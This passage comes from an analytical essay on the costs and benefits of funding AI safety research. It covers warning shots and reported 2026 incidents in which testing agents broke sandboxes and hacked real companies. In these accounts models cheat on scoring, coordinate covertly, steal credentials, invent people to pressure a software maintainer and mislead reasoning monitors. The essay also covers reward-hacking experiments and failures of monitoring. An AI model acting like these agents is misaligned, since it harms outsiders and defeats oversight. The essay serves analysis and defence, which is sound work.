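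The formula becomes disturbing when the estimated stakes are very large. If 10 quadrillion future lives depend on preventing the catastrophe, an accident that killed a million people would be worth allowing if e exceeded q by more than one in ten billion. The same reasoning that justifies funding research to protect people can therefore just as easily justify letting them die. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to work harder on turning an accident into a ban once it has happened, which they call accident leveraging. But they also see reasons to prefer holding developers liable after an accident to requiring a licence before release, although liability is less likely to prevent the accident.

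### What people have done after accidents

A warning leads to prevention only if people notice it, blame AI, agree on a response and then keep to it. A post in the newsletter The Option Space, on warning shots and international agreements, examines several past crises. The table combines some of these crises with examples from *AI Survival Stories* and from *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), a post on LessWrong.

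| Event | What followed |
|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Many cancelled reactors, stricter American rules and no new approvals until 2012, but no treaty |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | A treaty within two years, and eventually a 98% cut in the chemicals responsible |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Two binding treaties within five months, on warning other countries and providing help |
| Fukushima, 2011 | A non-binding action plan, although the accident had the same severity rating as Chernobyl |
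| COVID-19 | Surprisingly little preparation for another pandemic, after 15 to 35 million extra deaths |
| Car crashes | Larger cars, despite more than a million deaths a year |

The number of deaths doesn't explain the differences. Nobody died immediately at Three Mile Island, but the accident changed an industry for decades. The Option Space concludes that international agreements are more likely when the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests are aligned, a suitable institution already exists and somebody has a solution ready. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and authority to draft treaties quickly before Chernobyl. Scientists had spent 11 years warning about the chemicals that caused the ozone hole before it was discovered, and the manufacturer DuPont had profitable substitutes by the time of the treaty.

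These cases can't provide a percentage for e, because The Option Space chose them partly for being well documented and often cited. They do suggest that accidents change behaviour much more often than they stop a dangerous technology worldwide. The treaties after Chernobyl didn't stop anyone from building reactors. *AI Survival Stories* adds that none of the successful responses has had to last a thousand years, as a ban on dangerous AI might.

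AI meets some of these conditions poorly. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that if AI helped someone start a pandemic, investigators might never find out, since they still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. People might also respond to an attack by wanting more AI. After disrupting a 2025 hacking campaign that had used its model, Anthropic argued that the same abilities made the model crucial for defence. If attacks got worse gradually, people might get used to them and never become alarmed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne add that a ban in one country gives others a reason to continue, and that AI becomes harder to give up as the economy comes to depend on it. If so, e falls over time, and earlier warnings are worth more.

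The incidents of 2026 are better evidence about AI, though none was a failure by the paper's definition. OpenAI's pauses after the Hugging Face break-in show that even an incident far short of a disaster can change what developers do. But most of the delays lasted only weeks, and the US government refused to slow development. Such an incident is evidently likely to make developers more careful, but probably much less likely to prevent a catastrophe for good.

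Some advocates of regulation think people shouldn't wait for accidents. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, calls it a fantasy that a small disaster will bring easy support for AI safety. According to a passage on the page of her post, a system that tries to deceive people and fails may look incompetent or even adorable, and a near miss can reassure people as easily as it alarms them. *Warning shots* (2026), a post from the newsletter The Real AI, argues that politicians will act without a catastrophe once they understand that AI could kill them too. Its example is that governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. But the United States built the bomb anyway, so the example shows that governments can foresee a danger, not that they will hold back because of it.

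To estimate e roughly, suppose there is a 50% chance that people blame AI for an accident, a 30% chance that the main AI-developing country then passes a strong law, a 20% chance that its rivals do the same, and a 50% chance that the laws last long enough. Multiplying these gives an e of 1.5%. All four numbers are guesses, and a very deadly accident would justify higher ones. But even 1.5% may be higher than q for a measure that only fixes a particular fault in today's systems.

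### Stopping the accident without hiding it

Suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and a $1 million grant would lower it by one in a million if losing a warning did no harm. The grant also has one chance in 1,000 of preventing an accident that would have killed 10,000 people. If e is 1.5%, the chance of losing the warning from that accident raises the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 × 0.015 × 0.1, or 1.5 in a million. The grant then does more harm than good, even though preventing the accident saves ten lives in expectation.

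That calculation assumes that nobody learns of an accident that was prevented. If the safety measure also records what the system tried to do, and the developer publishes the record, people may still get much of the warning. If publication preserves half of it, the expected loss falls to 0.75 in a million, and the grant does good again. Half is a guess, and a blocked attack frightens people less than a successful one. But scientists discovered the ozone hole through measurement, without an accident, and that discovery led to the most effective treaty in the table.

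A funder can therefore prefer measures that expose dangerous behaviour to measures that only suppress it. Training a model not to produce a visible fault may hide the problem without removing its cause, while a monitor that blocks the same behaviour can also report it. The funder can require grantees to report what they blocked and whether the same method would work on more powerful systems. It can also pay for investigators and draft legislation that would make a warning more useful. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a forum post, argues that this preparation could matter a great deal because the response to an accident could easily be either good or bad.

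## Checking whether tests and publications cause harm themselves

AI risk research can also do harm directly. In a test of whether a model can attack computers, the model may attack a stranger's computers, and a paper about misbehaving AI may be used to train the next model.

To learn whether a model could help a criminal break into a network, testers need a capable model and a network that looks real. In a typical test, called capture-the-flag, they hide secret data on a simulated network and tell the model to break in and fetch it. They usually switch off the filters that block hacking in the public product, to find out what the model could do without them. Some testers also allow internet access, since real attackers have it. Each of these choices makes the result more informative but also makes an accident more likely.

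### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest accident of 2026 began with a test of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found ways to reach the internet and to leave each other messages on a message board. Greenblatt (2026), who helped investigate, says about 1,200 agents used the board, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages.

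Some agents searched other companies' systems for answers. Between 10 and 13 July they ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test data to a public page. They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the right answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had found them.

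In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and using the internet. The leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how much this mattered, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several other missed signs. OpenAI already had programs that monitored its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

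Besides pausing some training, OpenAI moved risky work to more isolated machines and required monitoring when it trains or tests its most capable models with tools. After a severe alert, staff should stop the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is broken or impossible.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, give an outside account based on six days' work at OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Agents had left their first messages in May, so the investigation did not cover how the behaviour began.

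### One contractor, several developers

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. All three cases happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that several developers pay to test their models. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it on.

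In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose passwords the model then used. In a third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

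Anthropic at first saw these cases as closer to operational mistakes than to failures of alignment, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it had relied too much on those statements. It had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model had generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model, which had seemed reassuring, also kept attacking in most replays. In August, while gathering transcripts for outside investigators, Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, among test runs that its first search had missed. A much wider search then found no other cases as severe. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents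 it disclosed in July.

Other developers had the same problem. Meta said that a mistake by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in an outside service (Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, in one case by guessing a password (Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*). Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports Google's view that the model did no harm, stopped each time it realised the company was real, and was not misaligned. Outsiders should check Google's account too, because Anthropic made a similar claim in July and had to revise it.

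Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. But Irregular runs thousands of simulations before a typical release, often within two or three days. At a rate of exactly one in 10,000, a batch of 5,000 would have a 39% chance of at least one incident. Irregular disabled the test with the problematic company name, notified the victims and expanded its manual review of what models do. It also plans to recheck fictional names before each run, because somebody may register a matching website after the test is built.

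### The British government's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately left internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test system and shut down every run within an hour. They found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

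| Tests | Runs | Runs that acted against real targets | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| AISI, all seven models | 122 | 10 | 8% |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 35 | 1 | 3% |

AISI's rate is much higher partly because every model had internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete within its limits, though agents sometimes misbehaved with correct instructions too. The model also mattered. In a follow-up published in October, Anthropic replayed the GitHub incident from one point in the run. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*).

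AISI now requires a specific reason for giving a model internet access. It is also adding monitors that can stop a run in progress, and checks to confirm that each task has a legitimate solution.

These accidents are not inevitable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that also tests advanced models, said in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders during its tests. But a tester that holds unreleased models without their usual filters is also an attractive target for attackers. Thieves stole a key to public models from METR in March, and attackers tried to reach its internal data in May.

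### The comparison with gain-of-function research

Virologists have argued for years about similar risks in gain-of-function research, which gives a virus new abilities to study them. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters said this would help health agencies recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics said that researchers could learn most of the same things from safer experiments, and that one infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic. The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017, when it introduced a new review process.

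In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. Fouchier replied that, with his laboratory's precautions, such an accident would take billions of years to happen. Their estimates differ by a factor of at least 100,000, mainly because they disagree about how well the precautions work. In 2026, AI developers discovered that their own precautions were weaker than they had thought.

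The risk falls on outsiders in both fields. Developers and testers learn something useful, but website owners and volunteers who maintain free software never agreed to take part. An escaped virus copies itself and nobody can recall it, whereas the 2026 agents still depended on the developers' computers, and engineers could shut them down. A model that could copy itself to outside computers and keep running there would be much more like a virus.

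The most important difference is that the altered flu strain would not have existed in the laboratory without the experiment, whereas a hacking test usually examines a model that the developer has already built and may release anyway. If the test is cancelled, the model is just as dangerous and the developer knows less about it.

### Models misaligned on purpose

The comparison is closer when researchers deliberately create a model that misbehaves. They do this to study the causes of the misbehavior and try out cures, as biologists do when they give mice a disease.

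In an experiment that Anthropic described in August 2026, researchers trained a large Claude model in 80 real training environments where it could earn rewards by cheating, then tested it in simulations of that summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other companies' simulated systems. It also tampered with its own rewards and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grading program. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model willing to do serious harm, and it gives developers a reason to repair faulty training environments.

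The risk in this case was low because another language model simulated the result of every action, so nothing the misaligned model did could reach a real computer. The training also made the model more willing to do harm, but was not meant to make it more capable of doing so. OpenAI had meanwhile produced something similar by accident, and its version was clearly more dangerous. It found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems had increased during a training run that contributed to its research model, and it then tested that model with working tools.

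Deliberately misaligned models could still do harm if somebody stole one or connected it to real tools. The danger grows with the original model's abilities, so researchers should use the weakest model that suffices for the experiment. Simulation also has a drawback, because a model may behave differently if it detects that its environment isn't real. Anthropic is cautious about applying its simulated results to the real world.

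### Writing about misaligned AI

Publishing a test can make it less safe to run. The paper and code for the test that OpenAI was using were online. Agents that reached the internet read both, used the code to work out the answers, and formed their mistaken idea of how OpenAI scored the test.

A broader worry is that writing about misaligned AI makes later models misaligned. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. That text includes novels in which machines turn on people and research papers about AI systems that deceive their supervisors. Developers then train the model to act as an AI assistant. If the model has learned from the text that AI systems lie and seek power, it may behave that way in its new role.

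Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varying only the training text about AI. They told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between acceptable and misaligned actions in a range of situations. A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI lowered this to about 31%. Adding artificial documents about misaligned AI raised it to about 51%, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. Training the models afterwards to be helpful assistants reduced these differences but did not remove them.

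So the effect is real in these models, but the experiment is weak evidence that publishing safety research is dangerous. The models were far smaller than today's leading ones, and choosing an answer on a test differs from carrying out a long task with real tools. The researchers also added far more writing about misaligned AI than any one research group could publish. The filter that produced the 14-point improvement removed fiction and news along with research. If AI risk research made up 1% of the removed material and contributed proportionately to the effect, it would account for 0.14 points of the improvement, and a single paper would account for almost none of it.

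Developers can also undo this harm fairly easily by leaving such papers out of the training text or by adding better examples. The 36-point improvement from documents about well-behaved AI was six times as large as the damage from documents about misaligned AI. It took research on misalignment to discover this, and in this case the benefit of the research made up for its harm.

### Local accidents and larger dangers

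The known harms of 2026 were local and did not come close to an existential catastrophe. The victims lost passwords and data and had to repair their systems. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 also deleted some of the real company's records.

A test could contribute to an AI catastrophe if the model were capable enough to spread to outside computers and resist every attempt to shut it down. So could the theft of an unfiltered model or a publication that explains how to make a weapon. Text about misaligned AI has a much weaker effect, but it could influence many models at once, because developers train on much of the same internet text. If those models failed in the same way, they could not reliably check one another. Published test results can also intensify competition between developers, which may matter more than any of these other risks.

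To judge a test, the funder can compare the chance that it prevents a catastrophe with the chance that it causes one that would not have happened otherwise. Suppose one new model in 1,000 would cause a catastrophe after release, and a test would catch such a model in time 20% of the time. Testing then cuts the risk from 1 to 0.8 in 1,000. If a dangerous model that the test fails to catch escapes during the test, the total risk stays the same, because that model would have caused a catastrophe after release anyway. The test does net harm only if it has more than a 0.2 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe with a model that would have been safe after release.

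A model that is safe after release can be dangerous during a test, because testers often switch off the usual safeguards. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on a released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that its research model was more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems when it ran with the public ChatGPT instructions and software.

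The accidents in the tests still revealed how badly misaligned Mythos 5 was, which Anthropic's own audits had given no warning of before release. They also showed that agents from separate tests could work together and that a model's written reasoning could mislead a program monitoring it.

But most of this could have been learned without real victims. After the accidents, Anthropic built a simulated task that could be solved only by exceeding the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Nobody had thought to run that test before the accidents. A funder can therefore support more such testing while refusing to pay for tests that put outsiders at risk.

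### Safeguards a funder can require

Most of these accidents had ordinary causes, such as an internet connection that nobody had checked, so ordinary precautions would have prevented many of them. In August, Anthropic asked outside testers of its unreleased, unfiltered models to follow a set of rules that would also make good grant conditions:

- Testers should block internet access by default and check before every test that it is really off.
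- They should confirm that the task has a legitimate solution, since models often look elsewhere when it doesn't.
- The instructions should say which systems the model may attack. They should also tell it not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no access.
- A monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the run if the model goes beyond its limits.

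The monitor shouldn't rely on the model's reasoning alone. When Anthropic later tested some new monitors on the old transcripts, those that judged the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because they treated the model's claims about being in a simulation as true. Rules about what the model may connect to don't depend on what it writes.

If an applicant says that a test needs the internet, the funder should ask which result would be lost without it, and whether a copy of the necessary websites would be enough. The applicant should also name a person who can stop the test without asking permission. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble in May, so the grant should specify who must hear about such signs and how quickly. Victims should hear quickly too, and a grantee that runs hacking tests could carry insurance to compensate them.

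For deliberately misaligned models, the funder can require simulated tools, strict limits on who has a copy, and a date for deleting the model. Grantees can describe the danger and the evidence in their publications without including details that would let somebody repeat an attack. They can also label documents about misbehaving AI so that developers can exclude them from training data, though this works only if developers respect the label.

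When something goes wrong, the tester shouldn't decide how much outsiders see. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators need, including complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts and staff for at least eight weeks. A funder can ask for a similar agreement before the first test.

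## Adding up gains and losses and deciding what to fund

Suppose a $1 million research grant has probability a of preventing an AI catastrophe and probability b of causing one that would not otherwise have happened. On balance it lowers the probability of catastrophe by a − b, which is the quantity called d in the earlier estimates. If N lives are at stake, and the same money would save 286 people through malaria nets, the grant's advantage over nets is

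N × (a − b) − 286 lives.

When a is larger than b, raising N can turn a poor grant into a good one. A grant that reduces the overall risk of catastrophe by one in 100 million saves 80 lives in expectation if N is 8 billion, and 100 million if N is 10 quadrillion. The first figure is lower than what bed nets would achieve. When b is larger than a, raising N only increases the expected loss, so higher stakes can't justify the grant.

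Pascal's wager has a worse version of this problem, because subtracting the infinite punishments of rival gods from their infinite rewards gives no definite result, while a − b always has a definite value. But a funder can find that value only from evidence about the research, which the appeal to enormous stakes was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A grant that probably helps but is still a bad bet

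Suppose a is one in a million. The funder thinks there is a 60% chance that any backfire would be mild, with b at 0.4 in a million, and a 40% chance that it would be severe, with b at 2.5 in a million. It might be severe if, for example, the method became as commercially valuable as RLHF did.

| Case | Confidence | Change in the probability of catastrophe | Expected lives, if N is 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
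| Mild backfire | 60% | Falls by 0.6 in a million | 4,800 saved |
| Severe backfire | 40% | Rises by 1.5 in a million | 12,000 lost |
| Average | | Rises by 0.24 in a million | 1,920 lost |

The average value of b is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 2.5, or 1.24 in a million, which is more than a. The grant is probably helpful, but it is harmful in expectation because the severe case does much more harm than the mild case does good. If 10 quadrillion lives are at stake, the expected loss is 2.4 billion lives.

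This research will probably do more good than harm, and an expert will say so if a funder asks. The funder also needs to ask how much harm the research would do if the expert turned out to be wrong.

The next table shows how far each estimate would have to move, with the others unchanged, to reverse the answer.

| Estimate | Value in the example | To break even | To do better than nets |
|---|---|---|---|
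| a | 1 in a million | 1.24 in a million | Above 1.28 in a million |
| Chance that the backfire is severe | 40% | 29% | Below 27% |
| b, if the backfire is severe | 2.5 in a million | 1.9 in a million | Below 1.8 in a million |
| b, if the backfire is mild | 0.4 in a million | Zero | Impossible |

More research on the mild case would be a waste, because even if the mild harm were zero, the grant would only break even. The funder should instead find out how likely a severe backfire is and how bad it would be.

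If the funder could learn for certain which case is true, it would make the grant in the mild case and buy nets in the severe one. That would save 0.6 × (4,800 − 286), or about 2,700, more expected lives than buying nets without knowing which case is true. Saving that many people with nets would cost about $9.5 million, so the knowledge is worth far more than the grant.

Real studies are less reliable. Suppose the funder pays for a short study that identifies the right case 80% of the time. The study might include a small pilot to measure gains in capability and interviews with engineers at several developers about what the method would allow them to release. If the study points to the mild case, the funder's confidence in that case rises from 60% to 86%, and the grant is worth 2,400 expected lives. That result has a 56% chance, so the study is worth 0.56 × (2,400 − 286), or about 1,200 lives,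 before subtracting its cost. But a study that is right less than about 64% of the time is worth nothing, because neither result would justify the grant.

The value of this information grows with the stakes. If 10 quadrillion lives depend on the outcome, knowing for certain which case is right is worth 3.6 billion expected lives. People who believe the stakes are enormous therefore have the most reason to investigate whether the research does more good than harm before they fund it.

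Funders also have reason to distrust the first estimate they see of a proposal's value, because applicants explain at length how their research could help but seldom estimate how it could hurt. The proposals that look best also tend to be overestimated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

The 60% and 40% in the example are guesses, and sometimes the answer depends on a guess that no evidence can settle. Suppose the typical research grant lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1 in a million, with a standard deviation of one in a million, so that many grants raise it. A particular grant is estimated to lower it by one in a million, with an error of three in a million. The adjustment formula that Amodei worked out for GiveWell lowers this estimate to 0.19 in a million. The grant would still save about 1,500 lives in expectation, despite a 42%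 chance of doing net harm. But if the typical grant instead raises the probability by 0.2 in a million, the adjusted estimate becomes an increase of 0.08 in a million, and the grant would cause about 640 deaths in expectation. Nobody has the records of past grants needed to tell which assumption is right.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves separates this kind of problem from a more familiar one that she considers harmless. Suppose someone stops to help an old lady across the road. The rest of both their journeys then happens at slightly different times, which delays other people by a few seconds and eventually changes which children those people conceive. One of those children or their descendants could become a dictator. These effects don't fade with time or cancel out. If each is equally likely to be good or bad, 100 times as many effects will typically leave a net effect ten times as large.

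Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Nobody can know whether helping the old lady will turn out for the best, but for every story in which helping her leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which walking past does. We can give both stories the same probability, so they don't change the expected value of helping. Some philosophers reject this reasoning because it can give inconsistent answers. Someone who knows only that a book's cover has one colour might give red a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not, or a much lower probability, because there are many colours. Greaves replies that this only shows that the reasoning needs limits. Doctors also rely on some version of it when they interpret a medical trial.

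Complex cluelessness arises when we have reasons to think that one option has systematically better long-term effects, different reasons to think that the other does, and no clear way to weigh them. Because these reasons are not symmetrical, we can't justify treating them as equally strong. A research grant fits this description well. A safety method might stop a dangerous system, but it might also persuade a developer to release one, and we have no reason to assume that the two effects are equally likely. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes.

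Greaves uses malaria nets as an example of complex cluelessness. Saving a child's life changes the size of the population for decades, and there are reasonable arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Charity evaluators count the deaths that nets prevent and leave out the other effects, which are also missing from the figure of 286 lives. So a funder who refuses an AI grant because of its unknown effects and buys nets instead is still funding something with unknown effects.

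### Replacing one probability with a range

One response to complex cluelessness is to stop using a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes long-standing models that instead represent a person's beliefs as the set of all probability functions that the evidence does not rule out. In the worked example, the funder might say only that the chance of a severe backfire is between 20% and 50%. The grant would save 1,440 expected lives at 20% but lose 3,600 at 50%.

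Greaves considers several rules for choosing when the better option depends on which probability in the set is used. Under a liberal rule, an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every probability in the set, so the funder may make the grant or buy nets. Under a restrictive rule, an option is permissible only if no other option is better on any of them. Neither choice is then permissible, so the rule is useless as advice. Another rule leaves it indeterminate whether either choice is permissible.

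In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) applies the maximality rule, a permissive rule of the liberal kind, to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money. He argues that the indirect effects of people's actions are so important and so hard to assess that many of the movement's priorities seem to conflict with the rule. For example, the rule may permit paying for an ill child's wish instead of saving a child from malaria.

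DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, points out that many consequences of an action have not occurred to anyone. People tend to think of the consequences that interest them or that their friends discuss, so a funder's list of ways that research could backfire is a biased sample, and nobody knows in which direction. DiGiovanni concludes that caring equally about everyone, everywhere and at all times, does not on its own give people a reason to prefer one option to another.

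DiGiovanni's main example is AI control, which means preventing an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. He assumes such work could do anything from lowering the probability of an AI takeover by two percentage points to raising it by one. Even if it lowers the probability by the full two points, the work can come out good or bad in his model, depending on the values he assigns to the futures that would follow. In one version, a future under relatively benevolent humans is worth 2.0 and a future under AI is worth 0.7, and the work is good by 0.0058 units. If the human future is worth only 0.2 and nothing else changes, the work is bad by 0.0122 units. He says he pulled his numbers "out of thin air", because he doesn't think anyone can justify narrower ranges.

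*The Case for Strong Longtermism* disagrees. DiGiovanni quotes its claim that no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which work on AI risk saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100, or ten lives per million dollars. But if 10 quadrillion lives are at stake, a net reduction in risk of one in a quadrillion saves ten lives on average. The claim is therefore almost the same as saying that no reasonable person could think the work does net harm. The evidence on RLHF, risk compensation and competition is too mixed to support that for every project.

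### Replies to the case for suspending judgment

Critics answer that a funder has to do something with the money. In Greaves's paper, a sceptic argues that a rational person settles on some probability and chooses the option with the highest expected value. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, notes that Greaves calls this the sceptical response while Mogensen calls it naive. DiGiovanni (2026), summarising the debate in *Cluelessness*, replies that having to choose doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer one option.

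That is correct, but refusing to fund the research is a gamble too, since it leaves a developer without whatever the research would have found. His argument applies equally to making the grant, refusing it and buying nets, so it isn't a reason to refuse.

Another reply is that people who treat options as incomparable can end up worse off. A funder that regards the grant and the nets as incomparable may swap the grant for the nets, and then the nets for a slightly smaller version of the grant, because the rule permits both swaps. It then has less than it started with. A funder can avoid this by remembering what it gave up. DiGiovanni points out that the objection works only if each choice must ignore earlier ones.

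The most practical reply is that rough evidence about whether the net effect is good or bad is still evidence. According to DiGiovanni, Lewis argues that people can judge which option is better at least slightly more accurately than chance, and that this is enough to choose. DiGiovanni answers that success at near-term forecasting is weak evidence that people can judge effects over the whole future, and that it is unclear how to weigh this evidence against the known biases. Others say that everyday decisions also have consequences nobody has thought of, yet people aren't clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni accepts this, but thinks the far future is different because people understand it much less well and keep discovering considerations that reverse their conclusions.

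Both sides have a point, because they are discussing different aims. DiGiovanni distinguishes between knowing that an outcome would be good and knowing that a project would bring it about. His argument about the value of human and AI futures concerns the outcome. A funder who wants fewer of the people alive today to die in an AI catastrophe can set that argument aside and ask only whether the project lowers the risk. Evidence that bears on this question includes developers' stated reasons for holding a model back, measurable correlations between safety tests and capability, and logs of what models did during tests.

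But someone who relies on 10 quadrillion future lives can't set it aside. Counting the far future makes N so large, but it also brings in everything nobody knows about the far future, so the argument for the wager is weakest when the stakes are highest.

The dispute is still open. A competition on the Effective Altruism Forum drew 76 essays on cluelessness. The judges gave several prizes but withheld the largest, worth up to $50,000, because the essays had not significantly changed their minds. The judges included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, two of the main defenders of the cluelessness argument, so this result shows only that the argument has no quick refutation that they accept.

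### Why safety research may be unlikely to backfire

McAleese is much more optimistic. He recommends "robustly positive" actions, which are very likely to help across a wide range of scenarios. He includes AI safety research because it directly reduces the risk and is unlikely to increase it. He excludes both speeding up AI and slowing it down because either could easily do net harm. Slowing down, for example, could let cheap computer hardware accumulate until many small groups could build a dangerous system.

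He gives little argument for the claim about safety research, but there is a good one. Suppose capability research employs 100 times as many people as safety research. A grant that adds one ten-thousandth to a year's safety work would then add only a millionth to a year's capability work, even if its researchers accidentally spent all their time on capabilities. If each year of safety work reduces the risk by one percentage point, the grant's intended work would reduce it by one in a million, while faster capability progress would raise it by one in 100 million by leaving less time for safety work. The researchers would have to be 100 times as productive at capability research as full-time capability researchers to cancel the benefit.

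Risk compensation is harder to dismiss, because it grows with the safety gain. But in road safety it usually cancels less than half of the gain, so the net effect is still positive. Harm from publishing papers on misaligned AI appears to be tiny, and precautions can prevent most accidents in tests. So for an ordinary project with no obvious commercial use, b is probably well below a.

This is a reasonable starting point, but it is weaker for a project that could be exceptional, because a few ideas matter far more than the average. RLHF may have been one of them, and McAleese published his paper in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. His word "unlikely" is also not enough, because a severe backfire was unlikely in the worked example too. Elsewhere in the paper, he warns that missing one crucial consideration can make a well-meant action harmful, so he also recommends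 more research on strategy.

A funder can combine these views by assuming that safety research helps unless a proposal has a specific, plausible way to backfire. The decision would then depend mostly on comparing actual proposals.

### Three grants compared

Three hypothetical applicants each ask for $1 million. The first wants to train AI agents to stay within the limits that users set, which would also make the agents better products. The second wants to test whether an unreleased model can break into well-defended computer networks. The third wants to write a standard for monitoring AI agents, together with an audit that a regulator could use to enforce it.

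| Way to backfire | Training method | Test of hacking ability | Enforceable standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeds up AI | Serious risk, since more reliable agents sell better and do more research | Small risk, unless developers train on the test | Small risk, and may slow AI down |
| Makes developers bolder | Serious risk if this fault is delaying a release | Possible if the result is reassuring | Small risk if the rule also limits what developers may release |
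| Sharpens competition | Small risk, because every developer will want it | Possible if it shows that rivals are nearly level | Possible if it binds only some developers |
| Hides warnings | Serious risk if it removes visible faults and leaves their cause | Small risk, because the test reveals danger | Possible if passing a weak audit reassures people |
| Causes harm directly | Small risk | Serious risk without strict limits on the model | Almost none |

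The training method has the most ways to do serious harm. It is also the project that developers have the most reason to pay for themselves, so funding it would most likely save a wealthy company $1 million. The money would be better spent on a part of the work that the company has less reason to do, such as finding and publishing the cases in which the method fails.

Most of the hacking test's risk comes from how the researchers run it, and ordinary precautions can remove much of that risk. It is harder to know whether anyone would act on the result. If the developer will release the model whatever the test shows, a is close to zero. The funder can ask the developer to say beforehand which result would delay the release.

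The standard has the fewest ways to backfire, but it does nothing unless a government adopts it. Suppose a good standard would lower the probability of catastrophe by half a percentage point, and the grant raises the chance of adoption by one in 5,000. The grant then lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a million. If one adopted standard in four is so weak that it falsely reassures people and raises the risk by half a percentage point, the net benefit falls by half. An applicant who has worked with a regulator, or who knows of a bill that needs such a standard, is therefore much more valuable than one who only plans to publish a report.

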